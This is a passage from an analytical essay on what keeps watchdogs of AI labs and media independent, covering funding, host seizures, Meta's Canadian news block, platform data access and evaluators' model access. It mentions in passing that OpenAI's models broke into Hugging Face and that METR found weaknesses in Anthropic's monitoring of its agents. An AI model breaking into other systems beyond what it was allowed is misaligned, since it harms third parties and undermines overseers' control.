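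Beattie and colleagues' method could test this. A researcher could take an undisputed event, such as OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, and count the stories about it in newspapers with and without an OpenAI licence. Newspapers with licences might already have covered technology differently, so the researcher should also compare their coverage before and after they signed, and their coverage of labs that do not pay them. One missing story would prove very little, because editors drop stories for many reasons.

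### Donors nobody can identify

Researchers can compare reports by funding source only if they know who paid. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue but is a type of nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Transformer reports that the group has publicly disclosed only one donor, Anthropic. Anthropic gave $20 million on condition that none of it went to influencing federal elections, so the $5.5 million or more that the group passed to political committees must have come from other donors.

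Its main opponent, Leading the Future, discloses somewhat more about its funding. The political committee, backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm a16z, names all its donors. But it also funds a separate group, Build American AI, that does not.

Public First Action is a campaign group and does not claim to evaluate labs. The secrecy would matter more if a monitoring body were funded the same way. If that body ranked Anthropic first, readers who knew about Anthropic's $20 million could look for signs of favouritism, but they would not know to do so for another lab if an anonymous donor held shares in it.

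Disclosing a donor's name does not remove the donor's influence, because a watchdog that annoys the donor still risks losing its grant. In the model, disclosure mainly raises the chance that biased reporting is detected, because critics know which findings to check first.

### Philanthropy

Most foundations that fund AI watchdogs have no obvious reason to stop funding one that criticises a lab. In the model, p_f and p_c are then about equal for reports on labs. This is the main financial advantage of METR's refusal to take the labs' money.

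Funding may affect a monitor's reporting much more on some subjects than on others. Suppose a foundation has spent years promoting a particular way of testing AI, and a watchdog it funds finds that the tests do not work. The watchdog could easily lose its grant for publishing that finding, even though the same foundation would gladly have funded criticism of OpenAI. Donor-funded monitors are therefore most likely to soften or withhold criticism when it concerns their donors' own projects and allies.

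Having several donors helps only if they make decisions separately. Suppose a watchdog has five funders, each with a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five leave in the same year is one in 100,000. If they all follow the same adviser, it is one in ten. For real funders, including the closely connected group that pays for much of the work on AI safety, the chance is somewhere in between.

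An organization that takes foundation money can also lose its sources, as Indymedia's Argentine volunteers feared when they objected to Ford Foundation funding. Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic support for AI assessment as unpredictable and too small to sustain the field.

### Paying years in advance

A company can give up some of its power over a monitor by paying several years ahead, as Meta did with the six-year trust for its content appeals body, the Oversight Board. The trust also means that Meta can't simply dismiss a member who votes against it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, members' contracts are with the trust's legal entity, and ending one requires the consent of a separate group of trustees, who serve fixed terms.

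But the board as a whole still needs Meta to add money to the trust. In the first year, a decision Meta dislikes poses little risk to the board, because the money is already in the trust. As the money runs down, members have more reason to worry about what Meta thinks of them. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that a similar trust for AI evaluators would depend on the companies' goodwill.

A better agreement would make the company pay each year for the sixth year ahead. If the company refused to pay after the board made a decision that damaged it, the board would still have five years of funding and could use that time to find other donors and tell the public what had happened. The company could still end the arrangement, but it would not benefit for years.

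An endowment whose income covered a monitor's costs would remove the need for top-ups. The Oversight Board's original $130 million is almost $22 million a year, and a fund that paid out 4% annually would need about $540 million to cover that. The watchdog with three staff, which spends $300,000 a year, would need only $7.5 million. That is a lot for a small organisation to raise, but a single rich donor could give it, and could not take it back if the gift were unconditional. The watchdog's leaders would then have little financial reason to listen to anyone, so whoever set up the endowment would need to give somebody else the power to remove those leaders.

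### Public money

A monitor funded by government grants doesn't need money from labs or donors, but it depends on politicians, who can take the money back, as Congress did with American public broadcasters' funding in 2025. A government that wants its country's labs to succeed might also dislike a report that embarrasses them.

A funding cut does more harm when it covers a larger share of a station's budget. Suppose two community radio stations each spend $400,000 a year. One is in a big city and gets 5% of its money from the government, while the other serves a poor rural area and gets half. If the government stops paying, the city station has to find $20,000, which it could probably raise from listeners in a week of appeals. The rural station has to find $200,000 from people who have less to give, and would most likely lose staff before it could raise that much.

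Pacifica, which gets many listener donations and few grants, would be close to the first station. But listener funding works best where many listeners have money to spare, so a country that relied on it alone would probably have good monitoring in its richest cities and very little elsewhere.

A body can also combine public and private money so that neither side controls its findings. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, receives money from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. According to Kalkar and colleagues, one committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, and both work independently of the funders and of each other. A carmaker that wanted to change a study would have to influence both committees. The industry or the government could still stop contributing, but the institute would not lose all its income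 unless both stopped at once.

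## What happens when a host or distributor withdraws its service

An outlet with secure funding can still lose its host or distributor. If a host shuts down its website, the outlet can restore the site from a recent backup, but a backup cannot bring back readers who found its articles through a social network or search engine that no longer carries them.

### How Indymedia lost two servers in 2004

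Indymedia rented two servers in London from Rackspace, a hosting company based in San Antonio, Texas. They carried the websites of more than 20 centres, from Uruguay to Poland, and about ten radio streams, and served 18 million page views a month. The fullest account of how they went offline is *Indymedia Server Takedown* (2005) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group that represented Indymedia.

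In April 2004 a public prosecutor in Bologna asked the United States for records about certain pages on Indymedia's servers, under the two countries' treaty on mutual help in criminal investigations. At the end of July a federal court in Texas appointed an American prosecutor to collect the evidence and sealed the papers. The resulting subpoena gave Rackspace until 13 August to produce log files on the creation and updating of those pages.

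The subpoena reached Rackspace by fax on 7 October, according to an FBI spokesman. The American prosecutor could not explain why it would have arrived almost two months after its deadline. That day Rackspace told Indymedia it had "received a federal order to provide your hardware to the requesting agency", and the websites and radio streams went offline. The next day Rackspace said a court had forbidden it to comment further. It returned the servers on 12 October, but EFF wanted to check that they were secure before Indymedia used them again. The sites were down for nearly a week.

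Because of the secrecy, Indymedia's volunteers had to guess who was behind the seizure. Many first suspected Switzerland, because in September the FBI had passed on a Swiss complaint about photographs of two undercover police officers on the Nantes centre's site. *Indymedia servers returned after FBI helped shut down media group* (2004), a report by the American press-freedom organisation RCFP, quotes an FBI spokesman calling the seizure "a Swiss case".

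In October EFF and the Indymedia centre in Urbana-Champaign, Illinois, asked the Texas court to unseal the papers, and the judge agreed in July 2005. The papers confirmed that the request came from Italy and that the subpoena covered only logs, not servers. They contained no gag order, only a statement by the court that nobody needed to notify other parties.

EFF's *Government Order Demanded Only Logs Web Host Rackspace Handed Over Server* adds that the logs the order demanded did not exist. This was presumably because Indymedia had set its servers never to record the IP addresses of people who read its sites or posted to them.

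Rackspace, however, said its staff could not find the requested information before a strict FBI deadline, so they delivered copies of the drives instead. Soon afterwards they found the relevant files and asked for the drives back. Rackspace understood that the FBI had never looked at the drives. A spokeswoman said the employee who wrote "hardware" in the email had made a mistake.

It is believable that Rackspace handed over too much because it panicked over a deadline. But its account is hard to reconcile with EFF's claim that no such logs existed, and it doesn't explain why the gag order was missing from the papers. EFF could not tell whether government agents had also informally pressured the company.

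Whatever the reason, Rackspace gave up far more than the law demanded. The servers also held an archive of emails between Indymedia's technicians and provided email for a refugee group unconnected to the Italian case. A host that hands over too much avoids a fight with the government and usually risks only the loss of a customer. EFF described Indymedia as one of Rackspace's biggest customers, so a watchdog with three staff and one rented server should not expect its host to resist more than Rackspace did.

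Keeping the machines in London did not protect them from a subpoena in Texas. A British minister told Parliament that no UK law enforcement agency had taken part. An outlet choosing a host should therefore consider where the company is based as well as where it keeps its machines.

### What mirrors can save

Indymedia's British site stayed online throughout because it had a backup server, according to Corporate Watch's *Indymedia Servers Seized* (2004). This is the best evidence for using mirrors, which are regularly updated copies of a site on other machines. Press Gazette, a British trade magazine, quoted Indymedia's side as promising "frequent mirrors and back-ups" from then on.

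A mirror is of little use unless a different company hosts it. Indymedia had two servers, but Rackspace hosted both, and both went offline on the same afternoon. In Democracy Now!'s *Indymedia Servers Seized in Britain Shutting Down 20 Websites* (2004), Devin Theriot-Orr, a lawyer and Indymedia volunteer, compared the handover to seizing the presses that print the Washington Post because of one story. The comparison slightly understates the harm. Sharing servers spread it to other centres, and most of the centres that went offline had not published the pages the Italian prosecutor was interested in.

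Mirrors don't protect confidentiality and can weaken it, because each extra copy can also be seized. Not recording IP addresses protected Indymedia's anonymous contributors better, because Rackspace then had no such records to hand over.

### Banning the people behind a website

A backup would have been much less useful against Germany's ban on linksunten.indymedia, a far-left publishing platform that the security authorities considered a forum for violent militants. In August 2017 the interior ministry declared the people behind the platform an association and banned that association, so moving to another host would not have protected them.

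Several people sued, but in January 2020 Germany's highest administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2020), dismissed their claims without deciding whether the ban was justified. Normally only a banned association can challenge its own ban, and the plaintiffs denied that any association existed, according to heise online's *Link to linksunten.indymedia*. To get a full hearing, they would probably have had to identify themselves as the operators of a site the government called a forum for violence.

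The court also held that the ministry had banned the group, not the platform, according to LabourNet's *Antwort an Kammrad* (2023). This distinction probably made little difference to readers, because the ban also covered the group's activities. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear complaints from five people affected by the ban, according to Anwaltskanzlei Adam's *Constitutional complaints from those affected by the linksunten.indymedia.org ban not accepted* (2023).

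By then somebody had put an archive of the old site online. In January 2023 police searched Radio Dreyeckland, an independent station in Freiburg, and the homes of people who worked there, because an article on the station's website had linked to the archive. A court acquitted the responsible editor in June 2024. The Constitutional Court later ruled that the search of the editor's home had violated the freedom of broadcasting, because the grounds for suspicion were too vague. Verfassungsblog's *Ein Verdacht ins Leere* (2025) discussed the ruling in November 2025.

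The editor won after more than two years, but the Constitutional Court did not decide whether linking to the archive was legal. Although the archive had preserved the articles, other journalists now had reason to hesitate before telling anyone where to find them.

### Canada without news on Facebook

Meta's block on news in Canada was an unusually clear test of what happens when a distributor withdraws. In June 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which requires Google and Meta to negotiate payments to news organisations whose work appears on their platforms. Meta argued that publishers benefit from Facebook, not the other way round, according to TRT World's *Meta to carry out promise to block news in Canada*. In August it blocked news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada. The outlets' own websites kept working, so researchers could see the effect of losing the social networks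 alone.

*When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured how engagement with Canadian news outlets on Facebook changed after Meta blocked news in Canada. The researchers, from the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University and the University of Toronto, collected posts from 987 of the outlets' pages between June and December 2023 and compared average engagement (reactions, comments and shares) before and after the block. National outlets lost about 64% of their engagement and local outlets about 85%. Almost half of the local outlets stopped posting on Facebook.

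This method has no comparison group of similar outlets that Meta left alone, so some of the change could be seasonal. But such a large and sudden fall almost certainly came from the block. Part of the fall was predictable, since Canadians cannot comment on posts they cannot see. National outlets may have kept more engagement because people abroad could still see their posts, in which case the 64% understates how many Canadian readers they lost.

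Most readers did not follow the outlets to other networks. A year after the block, monthly engagement with Canadian news had risen by only 600,000 on TikTok, YouTube and X, but had fallen by 8.2 million, or 43%, across those three networks, Facebook and Instagram combined, according to Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality*. The gains therefore made up for only about 7% of the engagement lost on Facebook and Instagram. In addition, 212 local outlets that had been active on social media stopped posting on any of the five networks.

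Engagement is different from readership, and Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* (2024) criticised the observatory for leaving out visits to news websites. It cited estimates from the web traffic company Semrush that visits in June 2024 were 28% lower than a year earlier for the Star, 7% lower for the public broadcaster CBC and 20% higher for the National Post.

The criticism is fair, and it suggests that the damage to big outlets was much smaller than 43%. It applies less to small local papers, which often had no other social media accounts. Publishers who spoke to Patterson (2024) reported losing traffic and revenue.

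News outlets outside large cities seem to have suffered most. *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the six months before Meta's block with the six months after it. Engagement across all platforms fell by 89% for outlets in rural areas and mid-sized cities, and by 48% for those in large cities. Some of Canada's biggest owners of local papers were in financial trouble at the time, so the block may not account for the whole gap.

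Researchers disagree about what replaced news after Facebook blocked it. Parker and colleagues found that links to known misinformation sites fell from 2.8% to 1.4% of all links in political Facebook groups. But NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that unreliable sources' share of engagement rose from 2.2% to 6.9% in the 90 days after the block, according to The Star's *When Facebook blocks news, studies show the political risks that follow* (2024). One study measured links and the other engagement, so people may have posted fewer links of every kind in political groups while paying more attention to unreliable pages elsewhere.

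Meta lost very little. Parker and colleagues found that political and community groups were as busy as before, partly because people posted screenshots of articles instead of links. A Meta spokesperson said the research confirmed that people would still use Facebook and Instagram without news. That made the block a strong bargaining tool, because Meta could keep it up for years, while a local paper might not survive that long.

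The block was still in place in late November 2026. An unnamed official quoted by Politico said the government and Meta had been close to a deal before trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed in August. Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money, in return for an exemption from the law. Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says* reports that Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said the discussions were confidential.

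Google got its own exemption by agreeing to pay Canadian outlets $100 million a year, but Meta would not have paid them for news on its platforms. A legal challenge to the block had been pending before Canada's broadcasting regulator for 290 days, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a commentary that strongly opposes the reported deal.

### Losing readers without a block

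A platform can also reduce a publisher's readership without announcing anything. Facebook ranks the posts that each user sees, and between 2021 and 2024 Meta changed the ranking to give news less prominence. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found pronounced drops in how many people saw and responded to news outlets' posts. The data are correlational, but the study compared news pages with other Facebook pages, which makes it less likely that the drops came from a general decline in activity on Facebook.

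Ranking changes are harder to contest than a block. When Meta blocked news in Canada, publishers knew what had happened and when, and they could complain to a regulator. An outlet whose posts gradually reach fewer people may spend months unsure whether the cause is a ranking change or weaker headlines.

AI answers could have a similar effect on search. Google now shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, that answer a question directly, so users may have no reason to click on a publisher's link. MediaPolicy.ca reports that Google is giving up significant advertising revenue to do this, which suggests that it will not reverse the change to please publishers. Lavigne and colleagues note that AI summaries and chatbots are expected to further reduce traffic to news sites. This is a forecast, and their data cover social networks, so they don't show how large the loss will be.

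The effect on a watchdog's income may be worse than the effect on its reach. Suppose a watchdog discovers that a lab has deleted a safety promise, and a chatbot accurately summarizes the finding in two sentences. The finding might reach people who would never have heard of the watchdog, but the watchdog would have no chance to show them the evidence, add them to its email list or ask for a donation. A watchdog funded by foundation grants could cope with this much more easily than one funded by its readers.

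Publishers can ask AI companies' bots not to crawl their sites by listing the bots in a file called robots.txt, as some Canadian outlets do. This may keep an outlet's work out of training data, if the bots comply. It may also keep the work out of AI answers, which would conflict with a watchdog's purpose of informing as many people as possible.

### When the distributor is also the subject

Google and Meta develop AI models and also own some of the main routes to readers, so unlike most companies that journalists investigate, they can affect whether anyone finds the story. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the social network X. OpenAI and Anthropic also distribute news when people ask their chatbots about it. Several news outlets, including The Canadian Press, are suing OpenAI and Anthropic over the use of their work in training, according to CityNews' *Meta pauses change to terms of service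 after publishers voice concerns* (2026). Those outlets may come to rely on the same companies to reach readers.

That conflict of interest does not prove retaliation. Meta blocked both friendly and hostile outlets in Canada because it objected to a law, not their reporting. 5 Kanal, the Ukrainian channel that lost its Facebook page, had not been reporting about Facebook.

Retaliation against a single outlet would be very hard to prove. If a watchdog lost 30% of its search traffic in the month after it criticised Google, Google might have punished it or might have changed its ranking for everybody. The watchdog could compare itself with similar sites that had not criticised Google. Retaliation would be unlikely if they had all lost about 30% too. A drop at the watchdog alone would be suspicious, though readers might have lost interest in its subject.

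Favouritism is a more immediate worry than punishment. Parker and colleagues identified a few outlets that Meta had not blocked in Canada, and MediaPolicy.ca complains that Meta lets some minor outlets post articles from The Canadian Press every day. Under the reported deal, Meta would also choose which publishers to pay for supplying content to its AI products. Editors could notice which outlets benefit even if Meta threatens no one.

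### What the remedies cost and what they miss

Outlets usually consider four ways to protect themselves. One is a federated network, a social network of many separately run servers that exchange posts, so no single company can remove an outlet from all of them. Mastodon is the best-known example.

| Remedy | Cost | Reach | What it cannot protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own server | Equipment, a place to keep it and somebody to maintain it | Adds no readers | The internet connection, the web address or the people who run the site |
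| Mirror with another company | A second hosting bill and regular tests | Keeps readers who can find the new address | Confidential files, which are now in two places |
| Email list | Low, though fees rise with the number of subscribers | Only people who have signed up | Messages that end up in spam folders, or subscribers' names if somebody obtains the list |
| Federated network | Little money, but staff time | Small so far | Followers who stay on the big networks |

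If Indymedia had owned its server, Rackspace could not have handed over the data without Indymedia's knowledge. But a mirror is much cheaper and does more to keep a site online, so a small body without technical staff should probably start with one. It should also practise switching to the mirror, because an untested backup may be months old or incomplete.

A mirror site does not replace a lost audience. Suppose a watchdog with three staff receives $5,000 a month in reader donations, half of it from people who click on links on one social network. If the network blocked those links, the watchdog could lose $2,500 a month, far more than a mirror would normally cost.

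An email list helps more, but few Canadians signed up for one once the block had begun. Lavigne and colleagues found that only 41% of Facebook users knew that news outlets could not publish there. Among the Facebook and Instagram users who did know, 45% said they had started visiting news websites directly, 36% said they now used a news app, and only 11% said they had subscribed to a newsletter or blog. That suggests fewer than one Facebook user in twenty signed up in response. An outlet should therefore build its list while the network still shows its posts, because afterwards it can't use the network to tell its followers where to go.

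The case for newer networks is mixed. Bluesky, which runs on an open protocol, accounted for a quarter of Canadian news organisations' posts by December 2025. But that figure measures output rather than readership, and only 5% of rural outlets were using Bluesky. Mastodon has a much smaller audience. Pehlivan, Park and colleagues (2025) excluded it from the data for *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch*, partly because surveys showed that it and several other platforms together reached only a "vanishing fraction" of Canadians.

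A small network could still be worth the effort for an AI watchdog if a few hundred journalists, engineers and legislative staff use it, because they can pass on an important finding to a much larger public. A rural newspaper, however, cannot rely on a few hundred specialists to warn a whole town about a wildfire, and under 5% of rural outlets had adopted YouTube or TikTok by 2025.

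## What observers lose when a company controls their access

A watchdog that loses its readers can still investigate, but it may have to stop if the company it watches withdraws the data, model access or computing power it depends on. Some people think such a watchdog is independent as long as the company does not interfere with what it publishes, while others think a company that can end the work at any time already influences it. Researchers who study social media had this argument long before AI evaluators did, and several of them lost their access.

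### Watching Facebook through its users' browsers

In 2020 researchers at New York University launched Ad Observer, a browser add-on. Volunteers who installed it sent the team copies of the political adverts Facebook showed them. The team published the results on a site called the Ad Observatory, and reporters in several states used them.

These copies were valuable because they didn't come from Facebook. The company has its own public archive of adverts, the Ad Library, but almost half the British adverts in it disappeared a few days before the UK's general election in December 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates algorithms. Someone relying on the Ad Library alone would have struggled to work out what was missing.

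Two weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook demanded that the team stop using the add-on and take down its earlier results. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who ran the project. Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, saying that the add-on broke Facebook's ban on automated data collection, evaded its detection systems and gathered information about people who had never installed it. Facebook had also offered the researchers its own data on ad targeting in the 2020 elections, but they declined.

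Clark added that Facebook had acted in line with a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. This removed Facebook's legal excuse but did not address its concern about privacy. McCoy replied that the "users" Facebook meant were advertisers who had agreed to make their adverts public. An independent expert could probably have settled what the add-on collected by reading its code.

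Facebook closed the accounts hours after Edelson told it that the team was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook’s Effort to Squelch Independent Research*. The timing is suspicious but does not prove retaliation, because the institute represented the researchers and Facebook had been threatening to act for months.

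Besides affecting the add-on, the penalty cut off the team's access to the Ad Library's data and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool for following public posts, although Facebook itself offered both to researchers. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who had been getting data through the project also lost access, including some who were measuring misinformation about vaccines.

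AlgorithmWatch gave up a similar project that year even though nobody had closed its accounts. About 1,500 volunteers had installed an add-on that shared their Instagram feeds so the group could study which posts Instagram favoured. The group concluded that politicians probably reached more people with posts that contained no text, and that Instagram probably encouraged users to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways. Facebook, which owns Instagram, denied both claims.

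In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that its project collecting data from volunteers' feeds broke Facebook's terms of service and European data protection law, because the feeds included pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch said its server deleted such data on arrival. Facebook also said it would have to move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, ended the project on 13 July and deleted the data it had collected.

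Facebook denied threatening a lawsuit, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The denial may be true, but a small organisation such as AlgorithmWatch could not afford to risk one. After the dispute, it could no longer use its volunteers' feeds to check whether Instagram favoured certain pictures or politicians.

### The end of CrowdTangle

Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle for everyone on 14 August 2024. It refused requests from dozens of groups to keep the tool running until after that year's U.S. presidential election. Meta said on CrowdTangle's help page that it wanted to concentrate on a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which it had designed to help meet new legal requirements for sharing data. Meta also said that CrowdTangle did not give a complete picture of its platforms (Ortutay, 2024, *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings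 ahead of U.S. election*).

Tens of thousands of people had access to CrowdTangle, but only "several hundred" researchers had reportedly got into its replacement, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*. Meta restricted the replacement to people at academic and nonprofit institutions, which excluded most newsrooms. A reporter at a commercial newspaper could no longer use Meta's tool to see which rumours about a hurricane were spreading fastest on Facebook.

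*Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) describes a survey of 36 users from 34 organisations, conducted three months before the closure. Eleven had applied to use the Meta Content Library and four had gained access. Respondents said the library did not let them track the accounts of individual public figures, for example to see whether a politician was inciting violence. It also limited downloads, so they could not easily analyse the data with their own software. People who expected the closure to harm their work were probably more likely to answer the survey, but Meta's own rules excluded newsrooms from the library.

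Meta's explanation should worry people who want a legal right to data, because a company can comply with a law on researchers' access by building a tool for them, and then close an older tool that also served journalists.

### How labs limit tests of their models

AI evaluators face similar restrictions. According to Charnock and colleagues, most have tested models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a model questions and receive its answers. Labs sometimes provide an unreleased version, or one without the usual safeguards, but the evaluator still sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

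Whether API access is enough depends on the test. An observer checking whether a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine needs only its answers. Finding out whether a model is hiding an ability might require examining its internal calculations or training it further, which an API may not allow.

Labs can also impose rate limits, which cap how many questions a user can send in a given time. These limits make rare failures hard to find. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of every 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With a limit of 1,000 conversations a day, that takes a month. An evaluator with only a week would have about an even chance of missing the problem. If the public had a million conversations a day with the same model, the model would give dangerous advice about 100 times a day.

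Withdrawing the model makes this worse. If the lab replaces it after the evaluator finds the failure, and another week of testing turns up nothing, the lab could say it had fixed the problem. But a week without a failure would happen about half the time even if nothing had changed. To compare the two versions fairly, the evaluator would need access to the old one and more time with the new one.

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside testing before a frontier model's release, about as much as GPT-4 had received. Labs now release new models so often that few would likely accept such a delay.

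An evaluator checking a model's safeguards has to try to get around them. A lab's terms of use may forbid this, and the lab may treat the evaluator as it would someone trying to misuse the model.

Many evaluators also depend on credits, which let them use a company's models or computers for free. Adan and colleagues found that none of the programmes used by African evaluation projects renewed automatically. Amazon's cloud credits ran for 12 months, after which researchers had to compete for more. None of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers could publish, so an evaluator might not know whether a result that embarrassed the company would count against the next application. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of support. This made it less dependent on any one company, but the team had to apply to each source separately.

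Researchers have long asked for protection from such penalties. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to create a "safe harbor", an exception to its terms for public-interest research and journalism. More than 200 researchers supported the idea the following year, according to the institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts*. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI, because people who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

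Labs' main access programmes are narrower than this. OpenAI and Anthropic give selected researchers free credits but still require them to follow the companies' usage policies. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours, which suggests that labs had not adopted general protection. An evaluator invited by a lab can try to negotiate protection in a contract, but a student who finds a dangerous flaw at home has to rely on the published terms.

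### Who designs a test and who can run it

Adan and colleagues developed a framework called PAAI, short for power, access, adequacy and independence, to examine these kinds of dependence. They divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what an evaluation tests, how it scores the results and who writes up the findings. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the evaluation needs, and over the terms on which others use them.

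The study applied the framework to twelve African projects dating from November 2022 to December 2025. It also examined the roles of ten members of an international network of government AI safety institutes in three joint tests. It sorted evaluators into four groups according to who held each kind of authority.

| Group | Who designs the test | Who controls what it runs on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
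| Extractive collaboration | Mostly outsiders | Outsiders | Kenya's institute analysed answers in Kiswahili for a test that Singapore led and ran |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Outsiders, or the evaluator has none | AfroBench compared models in 64 African languages using credits from Google and OpenAI |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition on computers that a foundation grant paid for |
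| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The European Union's AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that other institutes had designed |

The African teams that had design authority but lacked infrastructure authority were at most partly independent. Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti, a South African project that studied the sentiment of tweets, had both kinds of authority and were highly independent. SAfriSenti used university computers and cloud services that it paid for, and volunteers labelled the tweets, so an evaluator can sometimes keep control without much money.

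Money does not fully explain which members ran the models in the joint tests. Canada is rich, but like Kenya it had no documented role in running them. It may have chosen other work, but reports of the tests do not explain why members took their roles.

Kenya's experience shows the disadvantage of contributing to a test without controlling it. In the July 2025 test of AI agents, the institutes leading the work supplied the automated scoring tools, which were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice bad scoring in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring.

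The African finding is plausible but rests on very few cases. Three projects designed tests of models without controlling the infrastructure, and a fourth had partial control. The researchers classified all four as partly independent, in part because of how they defined independence. They also relied on public documents, which may leave out what smaller partners did.

Their decision to treat grants as more secure than companies' credits also matters. It is sensible over one year but less so over five, since Sunbird also needs its funder to renew the grant. If they had treated the grant as only partial control, Sunbird would have had high independence without full infrastructure authority, and the pattern would have been less neat.

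### Criticism from evaluators with limited access

Monitors have published findings critical of companies that controlled their access, and people can cite this as evidence that a monitor can depend on a company and still be independent. In 2026 METR reported previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, and with Redwood Research it contradicted OpenAI's early account of the Hugging Face attack.

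In 2025, a team led from the Kenyan company Qhala used public documents, without special access, to criticise HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. The team argued that the test relied too heavily on expert opinion, neglected tropical diseases and assumed Western medical conditions. It proposed a better test but did not run it. Adan and colleagues note that running it would have needed infrastructure the team did not control.

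Kenya's institute analysed the Kiswahili answers in a 2025 test of two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The models sometimes gave partly harmful instructions despite including a disclaimer. Outsiders can download both models' weights, so Singapore's institute was able to run them on its own platform, and neither developer could have stopped the test by closing an account.

These examples are good evidence that evaluators can publish criticism while depending on a company, but weaker evidence that the arrangement will last. AlgorithmWatch and the New York researchers had also published unwelcome findings before they had to stop. METR has done better so far, since Anthropic was still discussing further work with it months after the critical findings. A report that seriously damaged a lab's business would be a stronger test.

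### A legal right to data in Europe

European law gives researchers a way to get data without depending entirely on a company's goodwill. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. It covers research into systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children, and researchers must be independent of commercial interests.

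Article 40 gives researchers two routes to a company's data. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to the company for data already public on its service, such as posts anyone can read. Under Article 40(4), they apply through a national regulator for data that is not public. According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), the first route has been in effect since 2023, but the second took full effect only in October 2025.

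The first route was worth little when the social network X resisted. The European Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. The access X offered was equivalent to a commercial package costing at least $5,000 a month, which would take a fifth of the budget of the three-person watchdog described earlier. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the act. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) reports that €40 million of the fine was for failures over researchers' access.

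Researchers can also go to court. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, access to public data until 30 June for research connected with the Hungarian elections. The order removed X's limits on how much data the group could collect. The group had lost an earlier case, about elections in Germany, because it waited too long to sue, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). A watchdog that spends two months negotiating with a company might therefore lose its chance of an urgent order.

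In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promises to make access free, process applications faster and state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data. The last promise is close to the safe harbour that the Knight Institute had requested from Facebook eight years earlier. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, warns that the published details are too vague to show whether X will reject fewer people. The process was also slow. The Commission had published its preliminary findings against X two years before, and an AI lab could replace its main model several times in that period.

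The second route takes more of the decision away from the company. The regulator checks the application and sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes or mediation, and the regulator can end the access later if the researcher no longer meets the conditions. Most of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator matters most. As of 2026 it had not used this power, according to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*.

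Even a cooperative company may supply incomplete data. Stravato Emes cites studies that found the official research tools left out about half of what Instagram showed users on its Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. Volunteers' browser add-ons can help find these gaps, so a right to official data does not replace the kind of work that Facebook stopped in 2021.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has begun to apply to AI. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a speech in which the researcher Katrin Weller explained that the act has no category for large AI services and that ChatGPT can now search the web.

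The category does not fit ChatGPT well. Most conversations with ChatGPT are private, so the right to public data may not offer much. Requesting data through a regulator looks more useful. For example, researchers might be able to ask for data on how often ChatGPT sends voters to unreliable sources. They would probably find it much harder to get records of unreleased models, such as those that broke into Hugging Face, because the designation covers a service the public uses.

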